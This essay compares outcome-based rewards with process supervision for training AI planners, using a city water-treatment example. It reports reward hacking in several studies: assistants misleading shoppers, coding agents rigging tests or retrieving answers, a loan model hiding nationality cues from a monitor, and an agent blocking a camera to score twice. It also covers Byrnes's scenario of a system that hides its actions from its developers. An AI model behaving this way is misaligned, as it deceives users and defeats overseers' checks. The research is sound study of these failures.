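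*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that when a forecast can influence the event, the forecaster generally gets the best expected score by reporting something other than an honest belief. A system that forecasts illness for a city council could have a great deal of influence on the outcome, unlike the forecasts in *Future-as-Label*, which could not influence events that were already over.

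### Simulated hindsight

Liang and colleagues' shopping assistants learned to mislead customers because customers rated them before finding out what they had bought. The researchers' remedy, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), delays the rating. A simulated customer talks to the assistant and decides what to buy. A language model acting as a world model then simulates the result of that decision, and the customer rates the assistant after seeing it.

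The difference between the two kinds of rating comes down to whose beliefs determine the expected utility U:

foresight value = E[U(s)], with s drawn from the customer's beliefs after the conversation

hindsight value = E[U(s)], with s drawn from the world model's beliefs

Here s is the state of the world, including facts such as a television's resolution. Suppose the customer wants an 8K television, so that one is worth 1 to them and any other is worth −1. If the assistant convinces the customer that a television is 90% likely to be 8K, its foresight value is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the world model shows that it isn't 8K, its hindsight value is −1. A reward based on foresight therefore encourages the false claim, which a reward based on hindsight would discourage.

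In one set of simulations, Liang and colleagues found that training on immediate ratings raised satisfaction to 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. With simulated hindsight, satisfaction reached only 0.41, but true utility was 0.18. Even when the researchers replaced the world model with the assistant's own, much smaller model, true utility was 0.12. They argue that a weaker world model can work because its mistakes do not depend on what the assistant tells the customer, so the assistant gains nothing by distorting the facts.

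They also tested two trained assistants with 200 people. Participants had to find a product with a certain feature, could ask the assistant about features and price, and then decided whether to buy. They rated the assistant straight away and again after buyers had learned whether the product met the requirement.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
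| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings hardly differed, so an evaluator who used only those would have had no reason to prefer the better assistant. These participants were real people, unlike the customers in the training experiments, but the consequences were still simulated. Nobody paid for a television or lived with one, and the researchers supplied both the requirement and the facts about whether each product met it.

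These facts were easy to supply because each product came with a list of its features, but there is no such list for a plan that nobody understands. If a simulator of the city's water leaves out a harmful reaction between the disinfectant and the old pipes, every evaluator will see a simulation of thirty years of good health. Hindsight simulation protects evaluators from being misled by a persuasive assistant, but not by a simulator that omits relevant facts.

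The argument about the world model's mistakes is also weaker for plans than for shopping advice. An assistant can't change a television's resolution by talking about it, but a planning system decides which plan goes into the simulator, so training can find plans whose harm the simulator misses. This would be one way of gaming an outcome measure.

Liang and colleagues also prove that hindsight ratings approach the ideal as the simulated horizon gets longer, but the proof relies on discounting. Consequences after step N can change the comparison between two outputs by at most

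γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor and r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest possible rewards at each step. If each step is a year and γ is 0.9, a simulation of eleven years leaves out up to 31% of the largest possible total difference. If γ is 0.99, it leaves out up to 90%. For slow corrosion, the guarantee is strong only if the developer has already decided that later years matter little.

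### A business that researchers can replay

A shopping conversation involves one decision and one result, while the water plan involves many decisions that interact over years. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes, 2026) introduces SMB Bench, a simulation that is closer to the water plan. A language model runs the buying desk of a fruit and vegetable wholesaler for 90 simulated days. Every morning it reads the sales records and its own notes, then orders stock for walk-in shoppers and six restaurant and catering customers.

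The AI's mistakes cost money later. If it delivers less than a customer ordered, that customer gradually orders less over the following weeks. The AI can prevent this by switching on "cover", which buys the missing goods locally at about 2.5 times the wholesale price. But this uses up cash it needs for future stock. Its records also leave out sales lost because goods were out of stock.

Bansal and colleagues ran 16 leading models on six such businesses, under normal conditions and with two kinds of trouble. A simple fixed buying rule made an average profit of $6,412 per quarter. Only GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 did better, and the best of them made $7,749. A scripted version of an expert buyer's methods made $10,795.

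The models often identified the problem without acting on it. The researchers examined 323 quarters, run by nine of the models, in which customers reacted to short deliveries. In 69 of them (21.4%), the model wrote that orders were falling because of its own shortfalls. In only 12 (3.7%) did it also extend cover to all six customers within three mornings. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 attributed falling orders to outside demand on day 33 and did not switch on cover until day 71.

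The 3.7% somewhat understates how well the models protected customers, because it excludes cover that they set up in the first two days. By day 14, Gemini 4 Argon had full cover and GPT-6 Astra nearly full cover. Notes are also an incomplete record of why a model acts. But the same gap appeared in decisions about stock. In 50 cases, two OpenAI models wrote in their notes that they should have more stock after a shortage, but they raised their orders in only 8. When the researchers replayed those episodes with the extra orders, the businesses did better.

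The simulation's great advantage is that researchers can replay it. They can return to any morning, change a decision, keep all later chance events the same, and measure exactly what would have happened otherwise. Hájek argues that in the real world there is often no fact of the matter about this. To make the same comparison in a real city, researchers would need a second copy of the city with the same residents and weather.

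Before basing rewards on whole quarters, Bansal and colleagues tried a reward that was faster and easier to assign to a decision. They trained a model on single morning decisions about restocking onions and scored each decision on its own. The scores rose, but profit over 90 days fell. A decision that looked good for onions could be bad for the business because products share trucks with minimum orders, unsold stock ages from one day to the next, and all purchases draw on the same cash.

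They then trained Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, on the results of longer stretches. They took past runs by leading models, went back to a morning between day 60 and day 85, and had Qwen finish the quarter from there four times. A run scored 1 if it made more profit than the original and 0 otherwise. Training reinforced successful runs, but Qwen learned nothing when all four succeeded or all four failed.

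This yes-or-no reward worked better than profit in dollars. With dollar rewards, a run that crashed counted as a loss of about $65,000. Because training compared the four runs with one another, a single crash made the other three look good. If they each finished $45,000 above the crash, each received a positive signal worth $15,000, even if it had made less profit than the original run. Both methods used the same consequences, but turning them into dollar rewards taught the model to behave worse. On the same starting mornings, the share of runs that finished without crashing fell to 69% with dollar rewards, compared with 94% with the yes-or-no reward.

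After only four updates, the researchers tested Qwen on a business it had not seen. It reversed its protection of customers 1.0 times per quarter, down from 5.8, and lost more than $10,000 in one of 12 quarters, down from three. Profit improved by an average of $1,489, with a standard error of $1,133, so the true effect could plausibly range from a decrease of about $700 to an increase of about $3,700. The business still lost an average of $4,495 per quarter, partly because Qwen kept too little stock and had to buy expensive local goods to keep its commitments.

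The experiment is good evidence that training on delayed results can make a model's behaviour more consistent, at least in a simulation, but weaker evidence that a model can discover for itself what to do. Researchers had worked out by reading earlier records that Qwen should cover all customers from the first day, and the final test's instructions included this rule both with and without the extra training. Qwen also noticed the effects of empty shelves about as often after training (86% of the time) as before (85%), so training mainly improved how it acted.

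The delays were also short. The training runs covered at most 30 simulated days, and the researchers could repeat them as often as they liked. If each update had to wait ten years for real results, four updates would take 40 years.

An experienced buyer could judge the wholesaler's decisions and explain why the customers were leaving, and the scripted expert earned more than every model. SMB Bench tests whether a system can learn from delayed consequences in a world whose rules the benchmark's designers wrote. To train a system on the water plan in the same way, researchers would have to write the rules for how the new doses affect the city's pipes. If they knew those rules, they could probably judge the plan without waiting for anyone to fall ill.

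## Can consequences set the standard without supplying the training signal?

If the results of each water plan take ten years to arrive, developers can't use them to update a planning system a hundred times. A defender of the outcome criterion can reply that the criterion defines failure and doesn't also have to serve as a training method.

### Standards and methods

Utilitarians give a similar reply when critics complain that nobody can calculate all the consequences of every act. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most of them treat total utility as a criterion of rightness, which determines whether an act is right, and not as a decision procedure, which is a method for choosing what to do. Eugene Bales defended this distinction in 1971, and Henry Sidgwick had drawn it decades earlier, writing that the end that supplies the criterion need not be the end people consciously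 aim at. Similarly, a good investment is one with a high total return, but the best way to get one may be to buy an index fund without trying to predict returns.

A criterion can even count against its own use without contradiction. If people who try to calculate utilities make mistakes that leave everyone worse off, utilitarianism implies that they should stop calculating. Similarly, if rewarding a system for measured results teaches it to falsify the measurements, the outcome criterion implies that developers should reward something else.

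So the distinction answers the objection that the outcome criterion is incoherent or useless in principle. It helps a developer less, because the developer needs a numerical reward for the plan now, and a true definition of failure doesn't provide one. The two analogies also make the gap between the standard and the training signal look smaller than it is. A golfer sees where every ball lands, and investors trust index funds because they have decades of records of their returns, but nobody has a similar record for plans that work in ways people don't understand.

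A rule that works for people can also fail as a training reward, because training selects whatever behavior scores well, whether or not it serves the rule's purpose. An investor who follows a rule of thumb, by contrast, is not searching for investments that satisfy the rule and lose money.

### Supervising the process

The main rival programme would leave outcomes out of training as far as possible. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), an essay by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, sets out this programme for Ought, a non-profit research lab. Developers divide a task into steps that people understand and score each step by whether it is the right thing to do, whereas developers who supervise outcomes keep whatever has worked. Similarly, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it.

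One of the essay's examples is whether to take iron supplements. A system could clarify the question, search for papers, check whether each one is relevant, randomised and free of serious bias, discard those that fail, and summarise the rest. People can demonstrate or score each step, even if the supplements' effects take years to appear. For the water plan, separate steps might predict how each dose affects bacteria, list the materials in the city's pipes, and look up how those materials react with disinfectant.

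Ought claims two advantages for this approach. First, it works where outcomes are unavailable or very expensive to collect, as in government policy or the long-term effects of vaccines. Second, it avoids an imbalance that Ought expects if developers train only on outcomes. Developers can easily gather data on "30-minute consequences, not 30-year consequences", so their systems will be good at persuasion and poor at long-range planning.

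The other advantage is that a system can't game an outcome measure that plays no part in its training. Outcome measures never fully separate what is good from what only seems good. Ought expects that a sufficiently capable system will eventually corrupt a sensor or an institution if that raises the score more easily than doing the job.

There is plenty of evidence for milder forms of this. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes coding agents that rig the tests meant to check their work or search for published answers. In an audit of 731 attempts by one model at programming problems, 63% of the successes came from retrieving a known solution. Cheating that succeeds during training earns reward, so later versions cheat more. Developers can penalise a model whenever its written reasoning reveals a plan to cheat, but this can teach it to cheat without writing the plan down.

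Ought concedes that the history of machine learning favours training on outcomes. Early vision and language systems were built from parts that people had designed for a purpose, and systems trained as a whole on final results outperformed them. Training a whole system on any single measure will almost always give better results on that measure. A commenter on the forum version of Ought's essay adds that whoever maintains a process-based system will face strong pressure to train it this way. One reason to resist, given in a reply, is that a system trained only for results may behave badly in unfamiliar situations.

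### Byrnes's objection to grounded rewards

By contrast, Silver and Sutton want to give measured consequences a much larger part in training. Steven Byrnes, who works on aligning reinforcement learning systems, replies in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that a very capable system trained with such rewards would be dangerous. In one deliberately extreme example, an assistant rewarded for its user's fitness earns the most reward by forcing the user to exercise forever under threat of death.

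Byrnes expects two kinds of failure. The reward may give credit for something the developers did not want, as in the fitness example. Or the system may learn a goal that matches the reward during training but diverges from it when the system thinks of a new kind of plan. Today, developers notice such failures, edit the reward and train again. Byrnes thinks this will keep working, and keep producing impressive products, until a system plans well enough to foresee the correction. He expects that system to treat its developers as one more obstacle and hide what it is doing.

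Silver and Sutton would correct badly chosen rewards by letting users' satisfaction adjust which measurements count, so that a small amount of human feedback could guide much more learning. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* summarises two further arguments, that a system acting in the world could notice unintended effects and adjust, and that slow real-world tests, such as medical studies, would hold back reckless progress.

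Byrnes imagines a reward that combines 100 measurements, with user feedback setting the weights. If every combination would make a very capable system dangerous, a sophisticated way of choosing among them doesn't help. The weak point of this argument is the claim that every combination would be dangerous, because Byrnes supports it with examples rather than a proof, and thinks a safe reward function probably exists outside that set.

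User feedback corrects only the problems users notice, which limits its use for outputs that nobody can judge. A student of Spanish can soon complain that good exam results have not made conversation any easier, but residents have nothing to complain about until the pipes corrode in the eleventh year. Slow tests would catch the corrosion, but only if other cities waited for the results before adopting the plan.

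An obvious fallback is to reward the system only for short-term results, so that it has less reason to scheme about later ones. Byrnes objects that this also gives up the long-term planning that made the proposal attractive, and he suspects that really general AI will need long-term goals.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) try to keep some of the long-term planning in *MONA*, short for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score for an undesired strategy through several steps, at least two of which are useless without each other. It is meant to work even when no human can detect that anything is wrong.

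In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action at step i that gives the highest expected value of

r_i + γ × r_(i+1) + γ² × r_(i+2) + …,

where each r is the reward at one step and γ is the discount factor. MONA cuts off everything after the first term and replaces it with an overseer's approval:

r_i + A_i.

Here A_i is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer has to make this estimate by thinking ahead, without seeing what the action leads to.

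Suppose a planning system first designs the forms clinics use to report illness and then chooses a water treatment. The overseer slightly prefers clear forms to confusing ones. The reward for the treatment is higher when clinics record fewer cases, and confusing forms cause clinics to miss most cases.

| Forms | Overseer's approval | Later reward | Total in ordinary training (γ = 1) | What counts under MONA |
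|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Confusing | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The system learns to design confusing forms under ordinary training but clear ones under MONA. MONA works even if the overseer doesn't suspect a trick, as long as confusing forms don't look like a better idea than clear ones.

The example also shows why scoring each step is not enough. The overseer's scores were the same in both cases, but ordinary training let the later reward outweigh them. Farquhar and colleagues warn that process supervision often works this way in practice. When it does, the system learns to follow a process that looks good and also earns a high final score, which can make a bad process harder to detect.

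### What the experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues compared ordinary training with MONA in three settings, using the same feedback for both. In one setting, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them. The overseer, another language model, checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write one trivial test ten times. When asked to sort lists of numbers, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and its program returned whatever list it received. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but higher on a separate set of good tests.

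In another setting, a model had to judge invented loan applications without considering nationality. It wrote a summary that was supposed to leave nationality out, then made its decision from the summary alone. The researchers had constructed the data so that an applicant's finances pointed to the "correct" decision 70% of the time and nationality did so every time. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best possible average without nationality was

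0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4. The model with ordinary training scored higher, which it could only do by using nationality. A monitor that checked the summaries for any hint of nationality found almost nothing, giving an average penalty below 0.002 on a scale up to 1. The ordinarily trained model had learned to describe the same finances more gloomily when the applicant was English than when they were Welsh. When the researchers switched only the nationalities in the applications, its score fell sharply, while the MONA model's score hardly changed.

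The remaining setting is a small grid on which a simulated agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the round when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives figures from data the original team released. With ordinary training, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA, it never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

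That near-perfect result used near-perfect approval, which the researchers calculated from a policy that already did the task properly. Heath replaced this approval with the predictions of simple models that had learned from examples to recognise good and bad behaviour. The best version still never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, and an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. The experiment was also small, with 1,536 training steps where the original had about a million, and mostly one run per setting. As Heath points out, a learned overseer is itself a proxy, so the problem of oversight remains in another form.

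### What MONA gives up

Approval has to stay separate from results, or the cheating returns. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan task by having a fixed copy of the model make the decision from the summary, then using the score for that decision as the approval. The system went back to hinting at nationality. They are wary of rating advice in hindsight for the same reason, though they acknowledge that Liang and colleagues proposed it for a different problem, flattery within a single answer. Using a prediction market for the forecast could fail too, because traders might spot the hidden hints and correctly predict a high score, leading the overseer to approve a trick without noticing it.

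Because of this separation, the system gets no credit for a good idea whose merit the overseer can't see. In 2016 AlphaGo played Move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which top players first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that a system trained with MONA would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn. They deliberately accept that the overseer's judgment again limits what the system can learn.

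The paper proves that if approval for each action equals the results an expert could expect after it, the trained system does at least as well as the expert, and that with perfect approval it does as well as possible. But the paper doesn't recommend the method for today's systems, because developers can still catch and correct most of their cheating. It recommends the method for much more capable systems, where strategies that nobody understands may do more harm than good.

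MONA also does not prevent single-step reward hacking. A system can still win approval with one persuasive but misleading answer. The researchers advise keeping each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. If the system delivers a complete water plan in one document, the whole plan is a single step that nobody can evaluate.

### Who can recognise a good process?

Process supervision also requires someone who can tell a good step from a bad one, and reading the reasoning behind an output is just another way of examining that output. Its proponents must hope that when nobody can judge a plan as a whole, somebody can still judge each step.

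Sometimes that will be true. But the water plan could include a step that relies on chemistry nobody knows, as the air conditioner did for Yudkowsky's thirteenth-century reader. Small errors also add up. If a plan has 20 steps, each is right with probability 99%, and a single mistake ruins the plan, the chance that it works is

0.99^20 ≈ 82%.

With 100 steps it is 37%. Even if every step is sound, the plan can fail because none of them covered the old pipes.

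Outcomes also help determine which processes count as good. Doctors prefer randomised trials to anecdotes largely because conclusions from trials have held up better. The reasoning behind the heart drugs in the CAST trial was respectable, since the drugs did suppress irregular beats, and an evaluator who checked each step before the trial would probably have approved. Only the deaths of patients showed that suppressing irregular beats was a bad basis for choosing a drug. Even the engineers who trusted the Webb telescope had tested its parts and were using principles that had worked in earlier spacecraft.

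Some processes need no track record, as a defender of process standards could point out. A valid deduction never leads from true premises to a false conclusion, whatever happens to the people who rely on it. But validity doesn't guarantee that the premises are true. It also seems reasonable to value honesty for its own sake, in addition to good results, and to object to a system that conceals its reasons even when the concealment does no harm. But a system's honesty doesn't settle whether its plan for preventing illness prevented any.

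For outputs meant to bring something about, a process seems to get its authority mostly from the results of using it. If so, the two programmes conflict less than their slogans suggest, because we can define failure by results and still use a process for routine scoring.

### Choosing a judging method by its record

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a criterion of rightness can help people choose among decision procedures and improve them as they gain experience. A developer could use the outcome criterion in this way to choose a method for judging AI outputs. The developer would collect outputs whose results are known and have several judging methods score them without access to those results. The method whose scores best matched the results would then score outputs whose results are still unknown, and the developer would train on those scores.

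Ought describes a more direct mixture, in which a business adviser considers only actions that look good to people in advance and chooses among them using predicted long-term results. If results are instead used only to select the judge, no single output is rewarded for its consequences, so the system has less to gain from tampering with any particular record.

Suppose the developer has 200 old water plans and knows whether each one reduced illness compared with similar cities that didn't adopt it. In method A, engineers trace the reasoning behind each plan. In method B, a model compares the plan with earlier ones and approves it if it resembles those that worked. Each method predicts success or failure for every plan:

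| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 125 | 15 | 140 |
| A wrong | 35 | 25 | 60 |
| Total | 160 | 40 | 200 |

Method B was right on 80% of the 200 plans and method A on 70%. Only the 50 plans on which just one method was right show a difference between them, and B was right on 35 of those. If the methods were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur less than once in 100 comparisons. The 95% confidence interval for B's advantage runs from about 3 to 17 percentage points. Luck will have made some of the results misleading, but it affects the scores of both methods, and much of it averages out over 200 plans.

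This solves part of the problem of delay. Comparing judging methods requires only one ten-year wait, or none if the results of old plans are already known. The chosen method can then score thousands of new plans a day.

### When the record misleads

The comparison assumes that a method which does well on resolved cases will do well on the others. But cases don't resolve at random. Results come in first for plans that act quickly, that are easy to measure, and that were familiar enough for a city to try. Suppose 160 of the 200 old plans were of familiar kinds and 40 worked in new ways, while the 1,000 plans awaiting a score include only 100 familiar ones:

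| | Method A right | Method B right |
|---|---|---|
| 160 familiar plans with known results | 112 (70%) | 144 (90%) |
| 40 new kinds of plan with known results | 28 (70%) | 16 (40%) |
| All 200 | 140 (70%) | 160 (80%) |
| Expected for the 1,000 unscored plans | 700 (70%) | 450 (45%) |

Method B won because most of the old plans were familiar. It is poor at judging new kinds of plan, because resemblance to past successes doesn't show whether they will work, and it would do worse than a coin toss on the plans that matter. Rogero cites a similar problem in a study of models that learned to detect pneumonia in medical scans partly by recognising which hospital a scan came from, since some hospitals had more pneumonia patients. The models did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

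If the developer knows which plans are of a new kind, it can weight the old results to match the new mixture, as the last row does. The estimate is then much less certain, because it depends mainly on 40 plans. B's true accuracy on new kinds of plan could easily be anywhere from 25% to 55%. Weighting can't help if none of the old plans worked in a new way. It also can't help if nobody recorded the important difference, which is likely when nobody understands how the new plans work.

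Training makes the mismatch worse. Suppose one possible plan in 1,000 is harmful but gets a perfect score from the chosen method. There is only an 18% chance that a sample of 200 randomly chosen old plans includes any of them. A system that tries 10,000 plans during training will come across about ten, and because they score perfectly, it will learn to produce more of them. A method that was very accurate on old plans can therefore become inaccurate once its scores are used as the reward.

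Comparing too many methods also makes it likely that one will score well by luck. If 1,000 methods are each correct 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the luckiest will score about 80% on 200 plans, as high as method B. A larger choice also restores the incentive the arrangement was supposed to weaken, because it lets more information from the results into the training. Choosing between two methods passes on at most one yes-or-no answer, while choosing among a million passes on up to 20. If the system can alter the city's records, the chosen method may then be the one that most reliably approves plans to alter them.

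The best protection is probably to follow up a random sample of the plans that the chosen method is now scoring. If the developer arranged long-term trials for 50 of the 1,000 new plans, about 45 would be of the new kinds. Method A would be right about 35 times and method B about 22 or 23 times, and that difference would usually expose the mistake. But the results would take ten years, and by then the developer would probably be training a different system that makes different plans.
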